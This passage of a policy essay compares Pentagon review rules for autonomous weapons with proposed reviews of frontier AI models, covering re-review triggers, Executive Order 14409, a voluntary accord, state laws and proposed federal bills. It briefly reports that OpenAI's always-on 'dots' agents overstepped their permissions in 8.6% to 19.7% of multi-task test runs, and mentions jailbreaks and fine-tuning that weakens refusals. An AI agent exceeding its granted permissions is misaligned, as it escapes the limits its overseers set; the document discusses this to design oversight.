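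OpenAI could also relax these rules. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the reduction, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

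### What the Pentagon requires when a weapon changes

A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if it differs substantially from the approved version and falls outside the scope of that approval. The Department of Defense counts differences in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, and expected enemy countermeasures. The reviews also apply to an ordinary weapon that engineers make autonomous, unless its use is exempt.

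The Army could probably retrain its hypothetical drone on more pictures of lorries under the existing approval. But it would need both approvals again to use the drone against mobile radars instead of missile launchers, even if the airframe and most of the software stayed the same.

Smaller changes still require testing. Engineers must show that an update has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. They must also check whether the update adds new operating states, which describe what the weapon is doing, such as searching or attacking. If an update let the drone land and wait for a target, testers might have to examine that state separately. If it let the drone resume its search after breaking off an attack, it would change which states can follow which, and the whole drone might need operational testing again.

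The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. For example, a drone that worked well in spring may meet a new kind of decoy in autumn, even if its software hasn't changed.

### How these rules apply to models

Retesting after updates also suits AI, but the developer can't safely test only the part it meant to change. A language model has no list of operating states, and training that corrects one behaviour can change others. Every update therefore needs a broad set of cheap automated tests.

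Giving a model new tools is more like changing a weapon's mission or environment. A model that could only write text may become able to send emails, spend money or work for days without supervision, even though its weights haven't changed.

Customers can also train a model further on their own examples, which may weaken its refusals. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can test each customized version before it goes live and withdraw it later. Under OpenAI's framework, introducing such training may bring a model back under review.

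Publishing the weights ends most of this control, since the developer can't retest, monitor or recall other people's copies. A reviewer therefore has to consider what outsiders could turn the model into over several years, with further training and better software. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights. This is a sensible minimum, but testers can't try techniques that are invented later.

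### Events that should reopen a review

The following list draws on the directive's approach and the AI incidents of 2026. A partial review covers only the checks that the change affects. The numbers are starting points that a regulator would need to adjust.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights, standing instructions or safeguards | The developer runs automated tests and files the results |
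| A score for a dangerous ability more than 5 points above the last reviewed version | Partial review |
| New tools, or much longer work without supervision | Partial review before anyone relies on them, including employees |
| First operational use inside the company | Partial review of behaviour, access and monitoring |
| Customers gain the ability to train the model further | Partial review of the limits and automated tests |
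| Theft, a reliable jailbreak, or unauthorized access to outside systems, even in a test | Immediate report and restrictions, then partial review |
| Further training that uses more than 10% of the original compute | Review of the plan before training and of the model afterwards |
| Publication of the weights | Full pre-deployment review |

The developer should measure score changes and added compute from the last version that reviewers examined, not from the previous update. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised a score by 3 points would add 30 points without reopening the review. These triggers also depend on what has changed, unlike the three-year limit in the Coons-Reed bill.

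### A routine update

The finished model from the earlier example completed 70 of 100 practice attacks with its safeguards off. (All the figures about this model are invented.) The developer issues an update every week. This week's update shortens answers and fixes some coding mistakes, using 0.2% of the original compute. The updated model completes 73 of the 100 attacks, and the safeguards work as before.

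This update needs only automated tests. A rise of 3 points is within the limit and could easily be chance. In fact, 100 attacks are too few for a 5-point limit. If the model's true success rate stayed at 70%, the difference between two such tests would have a standard error of about

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The score would exceed the limit by chance about one time in five, causing roughly ten false alarms a year. With 1,000 attacks in each test, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, and there would be about one false alarm every three years.

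Running a thousand long attacks would cost $168,000 a week if each cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network did. The developer could instead run short tests of individual steps each week and save complete attacks for larger changes.

### A new agent tool

Three months later, the developer gives the same model its own cloud computer, notes that last for weeks, and the ability to direct 50 copies of itself. Nobody has trained the model further, so a rule based only on compute would not cover the change. But on networks with an active security team, the model now completes 45 of 100 attacks, up from 4.

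The review reopens for two reasons. The tool greatly extends what the model can do unsupervised, and it raises the model's score for a dangerous capability far above the limit. Reviewers should measure what the model can do with the tool, attack the safeguards during long tasks, and check that a user can stop all 50 copies at once. They should also recheck the security of the weights, since anyone who stole them could build a similar tool. They don't need to revisit the earlier findings on training data.

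Under the directive, a weapon that changed this much would need both reviews again. An early review would add little for a tool that involves no training, because engineers can build a prototype in days and test it. It is better to keep the early review for changes that need a large new training run.

OpenAI faced a milder version of this case in September 2026. It launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, 26 days after releasing the model itself. It tested the agents on new risks, such as malicious emails arriving while an agent worked alone. In 100 runs with 166 malicious emails each, no attack succeeded. Another test gave an agent a series of related tasks with changing permissions. The agent moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten, an increase that a review of Astra on single tasks could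 hardly have found.

But OpenAI applied Astra's capability ratings to dots and reported no new tests of dangerous abilities. This matters little for hacking, where Astra already has the highest rating. In biology OpenAI rates Astra High, so reviewers would want evidence that persistent agents don't bring it closer to Critical. OpenAI built one of its tests from employees' activity on dots, so employees were using dots before the launch. Under the list above, the partial review would have had to happen before employees relied on the agents.

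### Whether reviewers could keep up

The most serious objection is the workload. If seven developers each updated a model every week, reviewers would face 364 updates a year. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. Reviewers who had to approve every update would either delay them all or stop reviewing them properly.

The list avoids most of this work by leaving routine updates to automated tests. Suppose each of the seven developers has one update a year that exceeds a limit, four important new tools, and two new models. That makes 35 partial reviews and 14 full ones. If a partial review takes a team 10 working days and a full one takes 20, the total is 630 team-days, or about three teams working all year. Even if these guesses are too low by half, a modest agency could manage the work.

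OpenAI already sorts its own work in a similar way. It skipped the tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna, its smaller model, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level.

The arrangement depends on developers to sort changes honestly. Reviewers could check a random sample of the updates that developers handled themselves. If one update in ten belonged in a higher category, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. A developer caught putting updates in too low a category could lose the right to sort its own updates for a year.

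Re-review could also lead a developer to put off fixing a dangerous fault if the fix would reopen an approval. The rules should therefore let developers add restrictions, withdraw a tool or correct a fault immediately, and send reviewers the test results afterwards.

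## Choosing who decides and what the decision can be

A reviewer's finding has no effect until someone acts on it, and the rules limit what that person can decide. Pentagon officials mostly choose between approving a weapon and refusing it. AI reviews could allow more options, because a developer can release the same model to ten customers or ten million and can usually change it afterwards.

### The decisions open at each point

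| Decision | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The run starts as planned | The developer releases the version that reviewers tested |
| Approve with conditions | The developer improves its security, or trains only as far as the next checkpoint | The developer keeps untested tools switched off |
| Delay | The run waits for a missing test plan | Release waits while the developer fixes a fault |
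| Limit access | Only named staff may use the checkpoints | Only selected customers get the model |
| Refuse | The developer doesn't train the model | The developer doesn't release the model |
| Waive | An urgent run starts without a review | Defenders get the model before the review ends |

Limited access is probably the most useful middle option before release. It lets a few outsiders look for faults while hardly anyone depends on the model and the developer can still withdraw it.

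A long delay can amount to a refusal. If a model will be out of date in seven months, holding it back for six leaves the developer only one month to sell it while it is current.

Refusing to approve a model's release, unlike refusing to approve its training, also leaves a dangerous model in existence. The official who refuses should therefore decide whether the developer's employees may keep using the model, and whether the developer must guard the weights or delete them.

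### Where the authority comes from

The Pentagon pays for its weapons, so it can stop one by ending the programme. The manufacturer may lose business, but it has no right to make the armed forces buy its product. A frontier developer spends its own money and sells to the public, so a government needs legal authority or some other leverage over the company to stop a release.

The EU has a law that lets it restrict a model's access to its market. The United States has no federal licensing law for AI models. In 2026, American officials relied on voluntary agreements, the government's importance as a customer, and powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

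The June suspension of Claude Fable 5 relied on one of those powers. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Export controls can stop a model quickly, but they are a poor basis for routine reviews because they are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries and don't give a developer a list of safety tests to pass.

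### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The order relies on developers' cooperation, and any binding rules would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access to new models. The White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

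The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on has reached that level. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
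3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days come before the limited preview, so the developer may still change the model between the government's tests and general release. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could fall outside it.

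The order has no equivalent of the Pentagon's approval before development. The closest thing is the offer to assess a model still in development, but this is more like the informal talks between weapons programmes and the directive's working group. An assessment based on tests of hacking ability also needs a model to test, so it can't happen before training.

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Pentagon's operational test office also judges evidence without signing approvals. But adding an assessor would take time, and the government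 has only 30 days with each model.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies met the August 1 deadline to turn the order's outline into a working framework. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It arranged to discuss the framework with companies on August 4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

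By early September, critics had sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

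### GPT-5.6 and the two readings of the order

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of the government influencing a launch. OpenAI told officials about its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At their request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners on June 26, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

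This can be read as voluntary cooperation. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. OpenAI agreed to the request and received the go-ahead after 12 days, and limited previews are a normal step in releasing a model.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the system licensing in practice. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had shown its power over developers by restricting Anthropic's models. The order's wording does not rule this out, because its clause on licensing limits only what that section authorizes, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Officials could therefore ask for a developer's cooperation under the order and still have export controls available if the developer refused.

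The law firm Skadden also took the voluntary process seriously. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

Both readings are partly right. The order imposes no duty on developers, but a company that had just watched a competitor lose access to its market would find it hard to refuse a request. The public evidence is one restriction and one request that a developer accepted. A developer refusing a request and releasing its model anyway would be a much better test.

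The GPT-5.6 case also came before the August framework, so officials had no finished procedure to follow when they asked for the preview. The case is evidence of how much influence they had, but it provides little evidence of how the framework works.

Licensing is tolerable to developers mostly because they normally know the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and can appeal. If the frontier AI review is a licensing system, it lacks most of these protections. The Pentagon at least publishes its criteria in its directive, although it keeps its decisions secret.

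### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Staff monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everything.

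The accord covers training, which the executive order largely doesn't address, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company's controls work, but the accord gives them no power to delay a release, so the company still makes that decision. The company's board committee, like the Pentagon's senior officials, belongs to the organization that wants the project to succeed.

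The government's evaluator, CAISI, may have become less independent. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and is still part of the Commerce Department. But according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may make it harder for them to call a favoured company's model dangerous or a disfavoured company's model safe.

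### A reviewer who cannot block

If the reviewer has a deadline and no veto, a developer can wait for the review to end. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Democratic representative Don Beyer criticised the June order for continuing to let companies release their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

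A review without a veto is still worth having. CAISI's earlier work, for example, led Anthropic to fix weaknesses in its safeguards. If a review finds that a model can attack a widely used program, officials can also warn the program's maintainers before the model is released.

The weakness matters most when the developer and the reviewer disagree, or when the reviewer runs out of time. A weapon can't be fielded until three officials sign, but under the June order the developer can go ahead if the reviewer doesn't respond. A sensible compromise would let reviewers extend the deadline once, for perhaps 30 days, if they named the test result that worried them. Otherwise the developer could proceed. This would give officials time to follow up a serious finding without letting them delay a model forever by doing nothing.

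### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government in making rules compulsory, but none of them requires approval before training or release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits, the first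 such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws would give a reviewer useful evidence, such as a written framework to test a model against and a record of past incidents. But they are unlikely to stop a determined developer. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 1% of the $149 million in chip time for the example's training run. An annual audit can also miss a model that the developer trains, releases and replaces between audits.

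### Proposals for a federal veto

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). That month, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

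*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent organizations would verify models, and the government could block a dangerous one, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but it would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

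The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Beyer, Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

| Measure | Who does the checking | Can the government stop a release? |
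|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Not under the order |
| September accord | The company, and an auditor it hires | No |
| State laws | Mostly the developer; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No approval required |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent organizations | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent organizations | Yes, every covered model needs approval |
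| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if the danger seems unacceptable |

The FRONTIER Act's power to block works more like an emergency power than a licence. An emergency power requires officials to make a case that a model is dangerous, while a licence requires the developer to make a case that it is safe. This difference would often decide the outcome, because tests can rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When the evidence is unclear, an emergency power will usually lead to release and a licence to further delay.

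The power could be harder to use because the bill sets no federal standards. An official would have to explain why a particular model was too dangerous, without being able to cite a rule it had broken, and the developer could reply that a competitor's model was just as dangerous.

Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan "kill switch" bill applies at a later stage. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would do little about copies of a model whose weights had already been published.

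Hardly any of this concerns approval before training. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would allow CAISI to make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a frontier model. A limit on compute for the next training run would presumably qualify. The draft would also allow CAISI to require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues thought could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

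The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, and several generations of models could appear before then.

### What a second approval adds

Whether an early review is worth adding to a later one depends partly on how often each produces a wrong decision. As an invented example, suppose developers plan 1,000 models, 100 of them unacceptable. The review before training catches 30% of the unacceptable models, and the review before release catches 80%. Each review also wrongly stops 5% of the acceptable models that reach it.

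| | Release review alone | Both, with independent errors | Both, if the early review catches only what the later one would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable models built | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Unacceptable models released | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Acceptable models wrongly stopped | 45 | About 88 | About 88 |

The release review alone catches 80 unacceptable models and lets 20 through. If the two reviews make independent errors, the early one catches 30% of those 20, leaving 14. If the early review catches only models that the later one would have stopped, all 20 still get through.

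The early review wrongly stops 45 of the 900 acceptable models. The later review then wrongly stops 5% of the remaining 855, or about 43, for a total of about 88. Even if the two reviews' errors are independent, adding the early review therefore prevents 6 bad releases but causes about 43 more wrongful stops than the later review alone. Judged only on release decisions, the early review doesn't seem worth adding unless a bad release would do great harm.

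But the early review keeps 30 unacceptable models from being built, whether or not the two reviews' errors overlap. If one in ten of those models would be stolen or cause serious harm inside the company before release, the early review prevents about 3 such incidents. The main reason for an early approval is therefore to prevent harm that occurs before release. A reviewer could also reduce the overlap in errors by using the early review to check things the later one is likely to miss, such as how the developer will guard checkpoints during the training run.

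Most of the early review's refusals would be wrong in this example. It would stop 30 unacceptable models and 45 acceptable ones, so only 40% of its refusals would be justified, compared with 64% for the release review on its own. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were unacceptable, the early review would stop 3 of them and about 50 acceptable ones. Developers would also struggle to prove that an early refusal was wrong, because nobody would build the model.

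With these numbers, setting conditions before training works better than refusing runs. Suppose the early review lets all 1,000 runs start but requires strict security and longer final testing for the 75 it would have refused. If the longer tests catch 90% of the 30 unacceptable models in that group, 3 get through, along with 14 of the other 70 unacceptable models. That makes 17 bad releases, halfway between the 20 with final review alone and the 14 with refusals. Wrongful stops stay at 45 as long as the extra tests cause no additional false alarms. Developers still train all 100 unacceptable models, but they train 30 of them under stricter security.

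Real reviewers would not know these percentages. Belfield expected at most 20 frontier runs a year, so reviewing 1,000 models would take at least 50 years. If 2 models a year were unacceptable, an early review that caught 30% of them would catch one about every 20 months, too rarely to measure its catch rate. Regulators could learn more by giving reviewers realistic filings with deliberate flaws, or models with hidden abilities, and counting how many the reviewers caught.

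### Objections to giving officials a veto

Officials may find it very hard to refuse a finished model. The developer would already have paid for the whole training run, and investors and customers would be waiting. The loss from a refusal would be immediate and visible, but nobody could point to the harm it had prevented. This is a problem for a system that relies only on the second approval.

But the money is gone whatever the official decides, so the decision should depend only on future benefits and harms. Reviewers can make this easier to follow by agreeing before training on which results would rule out release, and by allowing limited access when the evidence is mixed. They also have an advantage over Pentagon officials, who must write off their own department's money when they cancel a weapon.

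Political abuse is a more serious worry. The Center for American Progress gave the example of a president who treats one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's, so that only one side gets the newest models before an election. It also feared that officials would secretly demand changes to what models tell people, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, but the Center accepted that the restriction might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

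A statute could reduce this danger, because officials already have leverage through export controls and government contracts. The Center wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Requiring several officials to agree on a refusal would also help, though less than readers might expect from the Pentagon's three signatures, since a president can usually replace all three officials. Courts would probably be the more important protection if they could act within weeks.

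Licensing can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Stan pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House largely left out developers of open-source models when it previewed its framework. A large company can pay for lawyers and spare chips and withstand a month's delay more easily than a new one can, so OpenAI's support for compulsory evaluations could be partly self-interested.

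High thresholds remove much of this burden. A student or small firm would never come near 10^26 FLOP, and New York's law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The remaining advantage comes from knowing the rules and getting early access, so officials should publish the rules and the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists suggested criteria based on what an organization does, so a water company could qualify because it runs critical infrastructure, even without White House connections.

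Some secrecy is justified. If officials published the test questions, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government was looking for. But just as a driving examiner can publish what counts as a failure without revealing the route, the government could classify the tests and still publish the types of danger it tests for, the decisions it can make, its deadlines and how to appeal.

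The final objection is that reviews would let foreign competitors catch up. If American developers were six months ahead, a 30-day review would equal a sixth of that lead, but they would lose less ground than that because they can go on training their next models while the government tests the current ones. They would mostly lose a month of sales and of learning from customers. A refusal before training could set a developer back much further, which is another reason to use refusals sparingly at that stage.

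If American reviewers refuse to approve a model's release, people can still use a similar one whose weights a Chinese company has already published. Reviewers should therefore ask how much danger a release would add to that of the models already freely available, which will sometimes be very little. This argument applies only to release. It doesn't justify skipping the security checks before training, because a foreign government that stole the weights of the best American model could give its country's developers the whole six months at once.
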